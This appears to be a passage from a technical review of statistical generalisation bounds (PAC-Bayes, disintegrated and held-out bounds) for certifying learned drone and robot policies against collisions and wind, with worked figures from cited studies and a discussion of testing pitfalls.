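Majumdar and colleagues tried the gradient method on the ground robot with 100 training layouts. The policy was still a weighted sum rather than a neural network, and it had ten free weights. The bound was 0.224, compared with 0.178 for the finite set, but the true cost was lower, at about 0.075 compared with 0.087. Choosing the policy with the lower bound would therefore have meant choosing the one with the higher true cost.

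Majumdar and colleagues also trained a neural network to guide a robot arm in picking up objects. With 2,000 training objects and 1,000 draws, they guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6%, and the policy picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the KL term picked up 78.0%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to overfitting and suspect that more draws would have improved the guarantee.

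A better prior is probably the most promising way to get a stronger bound. Gurgen and colleagues split their training environments into two parts. They train the prior on the first part by ordinary methods, draw a finite set of policies from it, and choose the posterior using only the second part. The environments counted in N therefore have no influence on the prior, as the bound requires. The split makes N smaller, which weakens the bound, but the bound still improves overall when the first part brings the prior close enough to good policies that the drop in divergence outweighs the effect of the smaller N.

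### Recent work on control and reinforcement learning

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that accounts for dependence between successive steps. It does so by including the mixing time, the number of steps after which a system's state barely depends on how it started. The number of samples needed grows as (1 − γ)⁻¹, compared with (1 − γ)⁻⁴ for earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning, where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. At the common setting γ = 0.99, those factors are 100 and 100 million.

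In four simulated locomotion tasks, the guaranteed performance rose along with the measured performance during training, and the policies did about as well as those from the standard algorithm. However, the bound depends on an estimate of the mixing time, and it is tighter than justified if that estimate is too low. More importantly for drones, the guarantee covers only new runs in the same task. It would apply to further flights through one hall, but not to flights through a hall with the obstacles rearranged.

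In *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems*, Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026) consider machines that differ, such as aircraft from one production line with slightly different masses. They drop the requirement that costs lie between 0 and 1, so a controller that strays ten times as far from its target can count as a hundred times worse. In simulation, their learned controllers did about as well as a classical optimal controller designed using the true dynamics.

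The proof requires known limits on the system's parameters and on the noise, and it applies only to linear systems. The bound may also be weak over long periods, because one of its terms contains at least the factor ρ²ᵀ, where ρ is a worst-case growth rate per step and T is the number of steps. If ρ is 1.1 and T is 50, that factor is nearly 14,000. As the theorem is stated, this term does not shrink with more data.

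Neither result gives a tighter bound on a drone's collision rate in new obstacle layouts, so the 2020 inequality and the versions derived from its proof are still the relevant ones.

### A bound for a drone that chooses at random

The bound applies to the posterior, which is a distribution over policies, so it covers a drone that draws its policy at random. In Gurgen and colleagues' method, the drone draws one policy for each new environment and uses it throughout.

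A bound on the average cost across the posterior is a poor fit if an authority approves one fixed configuration. Suppose the posterior puts 90% of its weight on policies with a cost of 0.02 and 10% on a policy that always crashes, which has a cost of 1. The average is 0.118, so a bound of 0.119 is valid. But a manufacturer who draws one policy and installs it permanently has a 10% chance of shipping a drone that crashes on every flight. As with bad layouts, a low average limits how common bad policies can be but doesn't rule them out.

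The problem also arises outside drone control. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient must get one consistent answer. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) still lists the problem as a limitation of classical PAC-Bayes bounds. Majumdar and colleagues left deterministic policies to future work.

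The bound does not cover a policy made by averaging the posterior, such as a network with every weight set to its mean. If half of the policies drawn from the posterior pass a pillar on the left and half pass it on the right, the averaged policy might fly straight into it.

For a finite set, the developer can put all the posterior weight on one policy, as in the worked example. The choice of policy is then no longer random, and the bound of 0.119 applies to that policy. A simpler textbook calculation, which computes a separate bound for each of the 100 policies and allows each bound to fail with probability δ/100, gives a tighter bound of 0.110 for the chosen policy. PAC-Bayes therefore has no advantage when a developer picks one policy from a short list. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, it is most valuable when the set of policies is very large and the good ones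 lie close together.

With Gaussian distributions over continuous weights, the posterior cannot put all its probability on one policy. Any single setting of the weights has zero probability under the prior, so the divergence would be infinite.

A disintegrated bound solves this by covering one policy drawn from the posterior. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, restate an earlier theorem by Rivasplata and colleagues. Applied to a drone policy π drawn from P, it gives

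$$\mathrm{kl}\big(C_S(\pi)\,\|\,C_D(\pi)\big) \le \frac{1}{N}\left[\ln\frac{P(\pi)}{P_0(\pi)} + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{N}}{\delta}\right]$$

For continuous weights, the fraction P(π)/P₀(π) is a ratio of probability densities. The formula is nearly the same as before, but the 99% now covers the draw of the policy as well as the draw of the sample. A manufacturer could draw a policy once, record it, and submit it for approval.

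The manufacturer has to choose the training algorithm in advance, because this bound covers only the posterior that the algorithm produces. It also covers only one policy drawn from that posterior, so someone who draws ten policies and keeps the one with the lowest bound has to divide δ by ten.

Viallard and colleagues found that the ratio of P to P₀ varies so much between draws that training on this bound is difficult. Their version is steadier because it uses a divergence between the two distributions, but it adds a term of ln(8/δ²)/N, which they put at about 0.002 for 5,000 examples at 95% confidence. For 1,000 environments at 99% confidence, the term is 0.011, almost as much as the entire right-hand side in the worked example. They proved their results for classifiers, but the results require only a loss between 0 and 1, so the reduction in the first table should extend them to drone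 policies.

Another remedy works for classifiers but probably doesn't transfer to drones. If a weighted majority of programs votes on each label, the vote can be wrong only when programs holding at least half of the weight are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the weighted average error rate of the individual programs. Leblanc and Germain improve on that factor of two and obtain bounds up to twice as tight as those of common alternatives, sometimes with a loss of accuracy. A drone's policies would have to vote on every steering command, and the resulting path might be one that none of them would have flown alone. The drone could crash in a layout that every policy would have crossed safely, so the proof of the factor of two doesn't carry over.

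The developer can also avoid the problem by choosing one policy and computing a held-out bound from fresh environments. This bound is valid however the policy was chosen, but it requires setting aside environments that could have been used for training.

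## What have such bounds shown for drones among obstacles and in wind?

Majumdar and colleagues used simulation to compute a bound on the cost of a learned policy for the Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone that takes off like a quadrotor and has wings for forward flight. They then flew the drone past real obstacles in a netted hall. Later studies from the same laboratory covered drones that plan from depth images and flight in wind, but mostly in simulation.

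### The Swing in the netted hall

Majumdar's group used the same kind of weighted sum as for the ground vehicle, but with 100 candidate policies instead of 50. Running them in 1,000 simulated layouts gave the guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. (An article from Princeton University gives 88.4%.)

The simulated drone is much simpler than the real one. It flies one metre above the floor at a constant 2 m/s, so the model needs only its position (x, y) and its heading ψ:

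$$\dot{x} = -u_0 \sin\psi, \qquad \dot{y} = u_0 \cos\psi, \qquad \dot{\psi} = k_p\,(k_u u_\psi - \psi)$$

Here u₀ is the speed and u_ψ is the steering command. In the third equation, the heading gradually approaches its commanded value. The researchers fitted the two gains, k_p and k_u, by recording how the real drone responded to steady and oscillating commands. They also limited the commanded heading to 45° either side of straight ahead, because sharper turns would have changed the speed and height that the model holds constant.

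In the hall, the drone carried no sensor that could detect obstacles. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer on the ground calculated what a 40-ray depth sensor on the drone would have measured. The computer then ran the policy and sent the commands to the drone by Bluetooth. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights with this set-up.

These flights mainly test the simulator. The bound limits how often a simulated drone fails in simulated layouts, and it applies to the real drone in the hall only if that drone fails about as often. The 18 successes suggest that a three-variable model was good enough for this, at least indoors and at 2 m/s.

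The flights test the guaranteed success rate of 88.6% only loosely. A drone with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed in at least 18 of 20 flights about one time in five. The flights don't test the 99% confidence level at all, because that would require repeating the whole procedure with many new training samples.

They don't test perception either. The computer calculated the distances from measured positions, so the policy's input never contained errors caused by glare, missing pixels or thin branches. A Swing with a real depth camera might crash more often, and neither the bound nor the 20 flights would have revealed it.

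Each flight also lasted only five seconds and covered about 10 metres. If every 10-metre stretch carried the same independent risk, a drone that only just met the guarantee would complete a 100-metre flight about 30% of the time.

### Planning from depth images

In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes 50-by-50-pixel depth images as input. Their simulated quadrotor flies through a tunnel cluttered with cylinders at random angles, so it has to pass over and under obstacles as well as around them.

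The network scores 25 motion primitives (smooth curves to different points ahead of the drone) rather than controlling the motors. The drone flies the primitive with the highest score, then takes a new image and repeats. Part of each score comes from a fixed rule that favours the deepest part of the image. That rule depends only on where a primitive ends, so a trained part with 13,943 parameters corrects the score for obstacles along the way.

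A network of this size could easily make a PAC-Bayes bound useless. Veer and Majumdar avoided this with the two-stage training that Gurgen and colleagues later adopted. They trained the prior on 480 layouts, which took about 22 hours, then drew 50 networks from it and used fresh layouts only to weight them. The divergence in this second stage cannot exceed ln 50, or about 3.9, however many parameters each network has.

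| Fresh layouts | Bound on expected cost (99% confidence) | Estimated cost in 5,000 new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.02% | 18.34% |
| 2,000 | 22.99% | 18.42% |
| 4,000 | 21.55% | 18.43% |

The cost is 1 − t/T, where t is the time of the collision and T is the planned flight time of 12 seconds. A bound of 21.55% therefore means the drone flies for at least 9.4 of the 12 seconds on average.

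Layouts used to build the prior can't also be used for the bound, which matters when each one is a scan of an actual place. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) describes how to build the prior from artificial layouts produced by a generative model, so the whole real sample remains available for the bound. The bound remains valid even if the generator is inaccurate, because the inaccuracy only makes the prior worse. In one simulated test, the layouts that stood in for reality had 23 cylinders while the generator placed 30, and the bound with 4,480 layouts was 16.8%.

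### Wind as a sample or as a limit

The bounds above do not cover wind. A developer can include wind by sampling it or by setting a limit on it, and the two methods give guarantees that mean different things.

When wind is sampled, each training environment consists of an obstacle layout and a wind, and the bound limits the average cost over both. The simulator can also draw gusts separately from the layout, but sampling the two together is more realistic where the wind depends on the layout, as it does behind a building.

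Sampling requires no limit on wind strength, and gales affect the expected cost in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose a drone crashes on 2% of its flights in ordinary wind and on every flight in a gale, and gales make up 3% of the sample. The expected cost is 0.049, so a bound of 0.06 would be valid even though the drone cannot fly in a gale. At a site where gales made up 20% of the winds, the expected cost would be 0.216, which exceeds the bound. Gurgen and colleagues object that a guarantee for one wind profile becomes invalid when the profile changes.

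A guarantee for bounded disturbances holds for every gust up to a stated limit, in any order and from any direction, so nobody needs to know how often each wind occurs. But the developer must have a model of how a disturbance moves the drone, and the planner has to leave room for the worst permitted gust even on a calm day.

### How funnels fit together

Gurgen's group chose bounded disturbances. Let w(t) be the disturbance at time t, and let W be the set of all disturbances that never exceed a limit γ. For each motion primitive j, engineers choose an inlet X_j, the set of states in which the manoeuvre may begin. A state includes the drone's position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation. The funnel F_j then satisfies

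$$x(0) \in X_j \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in F_j(t) \quad \text{for all } t \in [0, T_j] \text{ and all } w \in W$$

where x(t) is the drone's state and T_j is the length of the manoeuvre. A drone that starts in the inlet therefore stays in the funnel throughout the manoeuvre.

The exact set of reachable states has a complicated shape, so a program called JuliaReach encloses it in boxes. The boxes can make the funnel larger than necessary but not too small. The calculation took about five minutes for each of the drone's seven primitives, and engineers do it once, before any flight.

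A flight consists of several manoeuvres, so the funnels have to fit together. Manoeuvre k may follow manoeuvre j if every state in which j can end lies in the inlet of k:

$$F_j(T_j) \subseteq X_k$$

This is enough to extend the guarantee to a whole flight:

1. The drone starts in the inlet of its first funnel, so it stays in that funnel until the manoeuvre ends.
2. It then lies in the inlet of the next funnel, so it stays in that one too, and so on to the end of the flight.
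3. If no part of the chain of funnels touches an obstacle, the drone cannot touch one either. If some part does, the drone still cannot collide during an earlier manoeuvre.

Write C(π; E) for the cost of the funnel chain, which treats the first contact between a funnel and an obstacle as a collision. Write c(π; E, w) for the cost of the actual flight in wind w. The argument gives c(π; E, w) ≤ C(π; E) for every permitted wind. This remains true after averaging over environments and over policies drawn from the posterior P:

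$$\sup_{w \in W}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,c(\pi; E, w)\,] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,C(\pi; E)\,] \;\le\; \text{bound}$$

The middle quantity does not involve wind, so the developer can simulate windless flights, check whether the funnels around each path touch obstacles, and compute an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound. Because the argument applies to each layout separately, it also covers a different worst-case wind for each one.

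### Results with and without funnels

The simulated course for the quadrotor was 10 metres wide and 14 metres long, with 50 cylinders. On each flight, a network used depth images to choose up to 14 manoeuvres. After training the prior for about 62 hours, Gurgen's group drew 40 policies from it and evaluated them in 4,000 new layouts. They also tested a simulated car that changes lanes to overtake slower traffic on a five-lane highway. For the car, they trained one planner with funnels and another with only the undisturbed paths.

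| Planner | Bound on expected cost (99% confidence) | Estimated cost, no disturbance | Estimated cost, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |
| Car, with funnels | 16.23% | 13.77% | 14.44% |
| Car, without funnels | 16.66% | 15.78% | 17.38% |

(The drone's figures follow the table in the paper. A sentence in its text reverses the last two, which would mean that the disturbance helped the drone.)

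Without funnels, the car's cost under disturbance was 17.38%, above its bound of 16.66%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because that bound covers only undisturbed driving. But an operator who relied on it in wind would have underestimated the cost, and couldn't have known this from the bound alone. With funnels, both vehicles' costs stayed below their bounds.

The car trained with funnels also did better when there was no disturbance. This might be because training with funnels penalises passing close to other vehicles. But the study compared only one planner of each kind, so the difference could also be luck. The study has no drone trained without funnels for comparison.

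### How many layouts does the drone cross?

Gurgen's group interprets the bound of 19.7% as a guarantee that the drone will get through at least 80.3% of new environments. This does not follow, because the cost is 1 − k/14, where k is the number of manoeuvres completed before a collision. A crash on the last manoeuvre costs only 1/14, or 7.1%, and a crash on the first costs 1. Therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{14}\,\Pr[\text{collision}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{collision}]$$

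By the left-hand inequality, the collision rate is at most 14 times the expected cost. For a cost of 19.7%, that limit is 276%, so a drone that crashed late in every flight could still satisfy the bound on cost. Such a bound guarantees some complete crossings only if it is below 7.1%.

The simulated results also look worse under the right-hand inequality. The estimated cost with disturbance was 19.0%, so the drone must have collided in at least about 19% of layouts and crossed at most about 81%. It probably crossed far fewer. If every manoeuvre carried the same risk of collision, a cost of 19.0% would correspond to a risk of about 2.9% per manoeuvre, and the drone would cross about 67% of layouts.

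Veer and Majumdar take the same step when they interpret their 21.55% bound to mean that the drone will get through 78.45% of new courses. Their cost depends on when the drone crashes, so a crash just before the end has a cost near zero. A bound above zero on that cost therefore can't guarantee any complete crossings. The Swing's 88.6% does not have this problem, because every failure in that experiment had a cost of 1.

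This problem is easy to fix, because a simulation that records k for each flight also shows whether k reached 14. A developer can train with the graded cost as a surrogate and then compute the reported bound with a cost of 1 for any collision. That bound would be higher than 19.7%, but it would apply to the collision rate, which is what an authority is likely to ask about.

### When wind changes the camera view

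The chain of funnels in the proof comes from a windless simulation. In wind, the drone may finish its first manoeuvre a few centimetres to one side of its simulated position. Its camera then records a slightly different image, which may lead the network to choose a different manoeuvre. The drone will stay inside that manoeuvre's funnel, but nobody has checked whether the funnel touches an obstacle, so the cost of the original chain no longer bounds the cost of the flight.

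Gurgen's group acknowledges this effect but does not consider it a major problem, because a strong tracking controller keeps the drone close to its windless path and the images should therefore be nearly the same. The simulated costs did stay below the bounds. The argument is reasonable when one manoeuvre scores much higher than the rest. But if two have almost equal scores, for instance because a pillar stands straight ahead, a tiny change in the image can reverse their order.

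The published figures give some reason to think this matters. Under the formula, the bound of 19.7% implies that the average funnel cost in the 4,000 training layouts was at most 16.7%. The estimated cost of disturbed flights was 19.0%, although the cost of a flight should never exceed the cost of its funnels. The difference is about four times the standard error for a sample of 4,000, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of training layouts.

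This is still weak evidence. For the car trained without funnels, the same calculation gives an average training cost of at most 13.9%, compared with 15.78% in undisturbed tests. A changed view cannot explain that gap, so some other difference between training and testing may account for both gaps.

A developer could close the gap in the proof by showing that the neural network makes the same choice from every state in which a manoeuvre can end, which means verifying the network over a whole set of images. Alternatively, the developer could give each layout the worst cost among all the chains that the drone might follow. Even with only two possible choices at each of the 13 decisions after the first, that could mean checking 8,192 chains per layout.

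### How strong a wind do the funnels allow?

The permitted disturbance was a linear acceleration of up to 0.1 m/s², about 1% of gravity, plus a small twisting force. Without correction, that acceleration would move a drone 5 centimetres in one second and 1.25 metres in five.

The wind speed this represents depends on the drone. For a hypothetical quadrotor that weighs 0.5 kg and has a drag area of 0.01 m², the usual drag formula gives about 2.9 m/s, a light breeze. Including drag on the rotors would lower that figure. The fans in the flights by Tang and colleagues produced wind of up to about 7.2 m/s, which would push this drone about six times as hard.

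Developers can raise the limit, but this widens the funnels, so they touch more cylinders. In a course with 50 cylinders, the bound would weaken quickly, and eventually hardly any chain would get through. Even a disturbance of 0.1 m/s² raised the drone's estimated cost by about a fifth.

So the result is best seen as a proof of concept, for a wind that most outdoor operators would barely notice.

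### The Swing in front of a fan

Gurgen's group was still working towards real flights in wind when they published, but another study had already flown the Swing in wind. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) trained the drone's policy in simulation without wind, then flew the drone among real obstacles while a fan blew at up to about 5 m/s. They wanted to detect when a drone has left the conditions that its bound covers, but the flights also show what happens to a bound computed without wind when the drone flies in wind.

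The researchers used a disintegrated bound, so the drone flew one fixed policy. The policy chose among motion primitives on the basis of a depth image, which again came from motion capture. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers had recorded the path of each primitive from real flights. The cost measured how close the drone came to an obstacle:

$$\text{cost} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_{\min}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}\right)$$

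Here d_min is the smallest distance to an obstacle that the depth sensor recorded, and d_thresh was 30 centimetres in the real flights. The cost is 1 if the drone touches an obstacle and 0 if it stays at least 30 centimetres away.

The drone made ten flights in each setting, and the researchers compared the average cost with the bound. If the average exceeds the bound by τ, the p-value for the hypothesis that conditions are no worse than in training is at most exp(−2nτ²), where n is the number of flights.

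The test detected no change without wind, but it did detect one with the fan at full power. With ten flights, the p-value drops below 5% only when the average cost exceeds the bound by a margin τ of at least 0.39. The excess in full wind must therefore have been at least that large, which is equivalent to losing about 12 centimetres of clearance. Narrower gaps between the obstacles had a smaller effect. The p-value that Farid's group reports implies an excess of about 0.29, too small for the test to detect.

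The windless result is limited evidence that the simulator is accurate, because a test that needs an excess of 0.39 would miss a moderate difference between simulation and reality. The result is consistent with an accurate simulator, but also with one that underestimated the cost by 0.2.

The failure in wind has two causes. A depth image contains no information about moving air, so the policy could not choose a different manoeuvre to allow for it. The drone also carried out each primitive as a fixed sequence of commands, without correcting for drift. A tracking controller like the one in the funnel study would probably have reduced the wind's effect, but neither study tested that on a real drone.

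*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) also uses the Swing, but its bound limits the rates of missed and false collision warnings, not how often the drone crashes. The warnings come from a program that the researchers trained to predict from depth images whether the drone was about to collide. They used 10,000 simulated layouts to train the prior and another 10,000 to compute the bound.

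### Drone guarantees and tests in 2025 and 2026

Some newer studies report far fewer collisions than the funnel study, but their evidence is of a different kind. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) trained a neural network as a control barrier function for a quadrotor. A worst-case guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold everywhere in the relevant region, but in a point-by-point check it held in 99.1% of the region at hover and in at least 99.9% elsewhere.

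They therefore added a check on each command and a brake, which intervened in 2 to 13% of time steps. From 576 starting positions, the simulated drone had no collisions with the check, compared with five without it. In those five, the drone overlapped an obstacle by at most 6.6 centimetres.

Half of the 576 starts were on held-out maps. If every map had 12 starts, as the first one did, there were 24 held-out maps. A generalisation bound over new maps would have to use 24 as its sample size rather than 288, because all the starts on one map share the same obstacles.

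*Distributionally Robust Acceleration Control Barrier Filter for Efficient UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) includes real flights in which people threw obstacles at a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. The filter kept the separation above the required 0.2 metres. The three hardware experiments show that the filter can work but give little information about how often it would fail.

Azad and colleagues ran larger tests in simulation. They report that, in their 18 settings with static obstacles, their policy reduced the collision rate by 65% compared with the best earlier method. They designed those settings themselves, so the flights aren't a random sample from any stated distribution of environments.

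*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports a success rate of 99.0% in 2,112 simulated scenarios with eight obstacles, twice the number in the standard setting. A flight could evidently count as a success despite a collision, since one competing method had a success rate of 97.7% and a collision rate of 92.75% in the standard setting. The new policy's collision rate in that setting was only 0.44%, but its 99.0% success rate in the denser scenarios may include flights with collisions. A certifier would need to know how many collisions occurred in the denser scenarios and how the researchers sampled those scenarios.

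## Can a finished policy be certified from test runs alone?

A held-out bound can certify a finished policy from test runs alone, in the mathematical sense. The developer freezes the policy, draws fresh environments from D, runs the policy once in each, and counts the failures. The bound requires no prior or KL divergence, so it works equally well for a weighted sum, a large neural network, or software from an outside supplier. But it requires many environments, and some common engineering habits, such as retesting until the numbers improve, invalidate it.

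### A test without failures

Suppose the policy fails in a fraction p of all environments. It then gets through n independent environments without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To turn a flawless record into a bound, the developer finds the failure rate at which such a record would have probability δ:

$$(1-p)^n = \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

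If a policy completes all n independent test runs without failure, the developer can state with confidence 1 − δ that its true failure rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n). A policy with a higher failure rate would have a probability below δ of doing so.

At 99% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so a bound of 0.001 requires about 4,600 environments without a failure. A bound of 0.0001 requires ten times as many environments, whereas raising the confidence to 99.9% requires only 50% more.

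The developer can also plan for a few failures. For a bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence, the test sizes are roughly as follows.

| Failures allowed | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 6,600 |
| 2 | 8,400 |
| 5 | 13,100 |

The developer has to choose a row before the test starts. The shortest test is often a poor choice, because good policies fail it. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the allowed rate, has only a 10% chance of completing 4,600 environments without a failure. Even at a true rate of 0.0001, the chance is only 63%. The longest test in the table raises these chances to about 36% and 99.8%.

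### Eighteen successes in twenty flights

When there are k failures in n environments, the bound is the largest failure rate q at which k or fewer failures would still have probability at least δ:

$$\bar{p} = \max\left\{ q : \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i} \ge \delta \right\}$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k = 0, it reduces to the formula for a record with no failures. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) point out that no method can improve on the bound without adding randomness of its own.

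For a two-sided interval, the developer gives half of δ to each end. The Swing's 18 successes in 20 flights give a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. If the true success rate were 68%, the drone would succeed 18 or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, and if it were 99%, it would succeed 18 or fewer times about as rarely. The flights are therefore compatible with collision rates from about 1% to 32%, assuming that the 20 layouts were independent draws from one distribution.

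The usual bell-curve approximation to the binomial distribution gives an interval from 77% to 103%, which includes impossible values and understates how low the true rate could be. Schnitzer and colleagues avoid this approximation because, in small samples, its intervals can contain the true rate less often than their stated confidence level.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, obtain slightly tighter bounds from small samples. They study behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns by imitating human demonstrations. Because the count of successes is always a whole number, the Clopper–Pearson bound moves in jumps and usually holds more often than its confidence level requires. The researchers smooth out the jumps by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count.

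In one test, a robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 4 of 50 trials with a second red object on the table, and in 38 of 50 with objects of other colours. At 95% confidence, its success rates were at least 3.5% and 64.1%, respectively. A user who required 60% could accept the policy in the second setting but not the first.

The bound depends on the added random number, so a manufacturer could redraw until the result was favourable. For 38 successes in 50, the bound can fall anywhere between about 64.1% and 66.2%. A certification authority would have to make the draw itself or insist on the standard bound, which is the lower figure.

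The same study computes the largest average amount by which the bound can fall short of the true success rate. For 50 trials at 95% confidence, this is 11.8 percentage points. When planning a test, a developer who finds that gap too large can work out how many more trials to run.

### Bounds on the worst flights

Two policies with the same average cost can differ greatly in their worst flights. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager therefore bound four measures of performance. Suppose a drone's cost is 0.1 in 90% of layouts, 0.5 in the 8% where it has a near miss, and 1 in the 2% where it collides. The last two columns give 99% confidence bounds, calculated for samples that match these percentages exactly.

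| Measure | Meaning | True value | 1,000 rollouts | 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average over all flights | 0.15 | 0.193 | 0.164 |
| Value at risk (95%) | Smallest cost that at least 95% of flights do not exceed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional value at risk (95%) | Average over the worst 5% of flights | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Failure probability | Share of flights that end in a collision | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.024 |

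The developer bounds the value at risk by sorting the rollout costs and using one of them as the bound. With 1,000 rollouts, the 50th-highest cost would be a natural estimate of the value at risk, and the 35th-highest is the bound. The method needs at least 90 rollouts, and with exactly 90 the bound is the highest cost in the sample.

The bound on expected cost replaces a fraction ε of the sample, taken from its lowest costs, with the worst possible cost, and then averages. The fraction is

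$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

or 4.8% for 1,000 rollouts at 99% confidence. This does little harm to an average over all flights. But the conditional value at risk covers only the worst 5% of flights, and 4.8% of the sample takes up nearly all of that tail. The bound then equals the maximum cost and says nothing. An authority that cares about the worst flights would learn more from the value at risk or the failure probability, unless the developer can afford tens of thousands of rollouts.

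Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues bound the whole distribution of a graded score at once. For a drone scored by its clearance, this would give upper bounds on the share of flights that come within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, 20 centimetres, or any other distance. With 50 flights at 95% confidence, a simple version of the method sets each bound about 17 percentage points above the observed share.

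Vincent, Feldman and Schwager tested their bounds on simulated robots that walk, run or swim, but not on drones. They computed each bound from 100 rollouts with a permitted error rate of 20%, and repeated this 1,000 times. The bounds held at least as often as the theory requires. The theory does not depend on the kind of robot, because it treats the simulator as a random number generator. As with the Swing, the bounds apply to a real robot only if the simulator is accurate.

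An authority could accept every policy whose bound is below some limit. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager prove that this rule accepts any given unsafe policy with probability at most δ. The fraction of accepted policies that are unsafe can still be higher than δ. For example, if manufacturers submitted only unsafe policies, every accepted policy would be unsafe.

### A thousand runs in one obstacle field

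The sample size in all of these formulas is the number of independent draws from D, and repeated flights among the same obstacles are not independent draws. Suppose the policy crashes every time in 10% of obstacle fields, because the gaps are too narrow, and never crashes in the others. A tester picks one field at random and flies there 1,000 times. There is a 90% chance that the tester sees no crashes, and the formula then gives a bound of 0.46%. Since the true failure rate is 10%, the bound is wrong 90% of the time, although it should be wrong at most 1% of the time.

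Flying 100 times in each of ten fields is better but still not enough. There is a 35% chance that all ten fields are harmless, and the tester would then report the same invalid bound of 0.46%. Counting the ten fields as ten draws gives a valid bound of 37%. A valid bound of 0.46% requires 1,000 separately drawn fields. Outdoor tests also need separately drawn wind conditions, since twenty flights on one calm afternoon share the same weather.

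Repeated runs are still useful when the outcome varies within a field. Schnitzer and colleagues need them for their limit on the share of layouts where a policy misses a required success rate, which they compute in two steps:

1. In each of n environments, the developer makes m runs and computes a lower bound on the policy's success rate there. Each of these bounds may be wrong with a small probability β.
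2. The developer counts the environments whose lower bound misses the required rate. From that count, n and β, the theorem gives a limit on the share of new environments in which the policy falls short, and it allows for some of the individual bounds being wrong.

For example, 90 layouts with 300 flawless runs in each, or 27,000 runs in total, would be enough to guarantee, with 99% confidence, a success rate of at least 95% on at least 90% of new layouts. With 20 layouts, the theorem could guarantee that rate on at most about 68% of new layouts, however many runs the developer made in each.

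Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds, simulated walking robots and a navigation task. They compared the guarantees with estimates from 10 million rollouts per task family. The guarantees held in every case and were close to the estimates at high levels of safety.

Extra runs in the same layout do little to tighten a bound on the collision rate across layouts. A developer who already has such runs can average the costs within each layout and treat each average as one observation.

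### Choosing the best of many policies

A test set is no longer fresh once the developer has used it to choose a policy. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager imagine 100 identical policies, each with its own rollouts and its own bound. The bounds differ only by luck, so the lowest one comes from the luckiest sample. If each bound holds with probability exactly 99%, the lowest holds only if all 100 do, which has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

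The correction is to compute each of the m bounds with a smaller permitted error rate:

$$\bar{\delta} = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/m}$$

This is the Šidák correction, and it requires fresh rollouts for every policy. If all the policies fly through the same layouts, their results are not independent, and the developer has to use the Bonferroni correction, δ/m, which is almost the same. With either correction, the test size grows slowly with the number of policies, because it depends on the logarithm of the error rate. For 100 policies, a test with no failures needs about 9,200 environments per policy to support a bound of 0.001, up from about 4,600 for a single policy.

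The researchers checked this on a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They chose the best of 20 plans using 30 rollouts of each, and repeated the choice 500 times with a permitted error rate of 20%. The uncorrected bound exceeded that error rate, but the corrected bound did not.

Neither correction covers the case where a developer studies the failures, retrains the policy, and tests it again on the same layouts. The new policy depends on the test set, so its score there is partly a training score. The safe remedy is to draw new layouts for every attempt and divide δ among the attempts. Alternatively, an authority could keep the layouts secret and reveal only whether each version passed. A developer told only "failed" cannot tailor the next version to those layouts, so it is enough to divide δ by a number of attempts agreed in advance.

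### Stopping when the results look good

According to Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, running trials until enough of them have succeeded breaks the assumptions. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a collision rate is below 10%. Twenty-nine flights without a crash are enough. If the drone crashes, the developer keeps flying and stops as soon as the ordinary bound falls below 10%. That happens at 46 flights with one crash, 61 with two, 76 with three and 89 with four. A policy whose true collision rate is exactly 10% has about an 11% chance of passing at one of these points, more than twice the permitted 5%. If the developer never gave up, the policy would eventually pass.

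One correction is to set in advance when the results may be checked and divide δ among those checks. With five checks at 1% each, the policy must complete 44 flights without a failure instead of 29.

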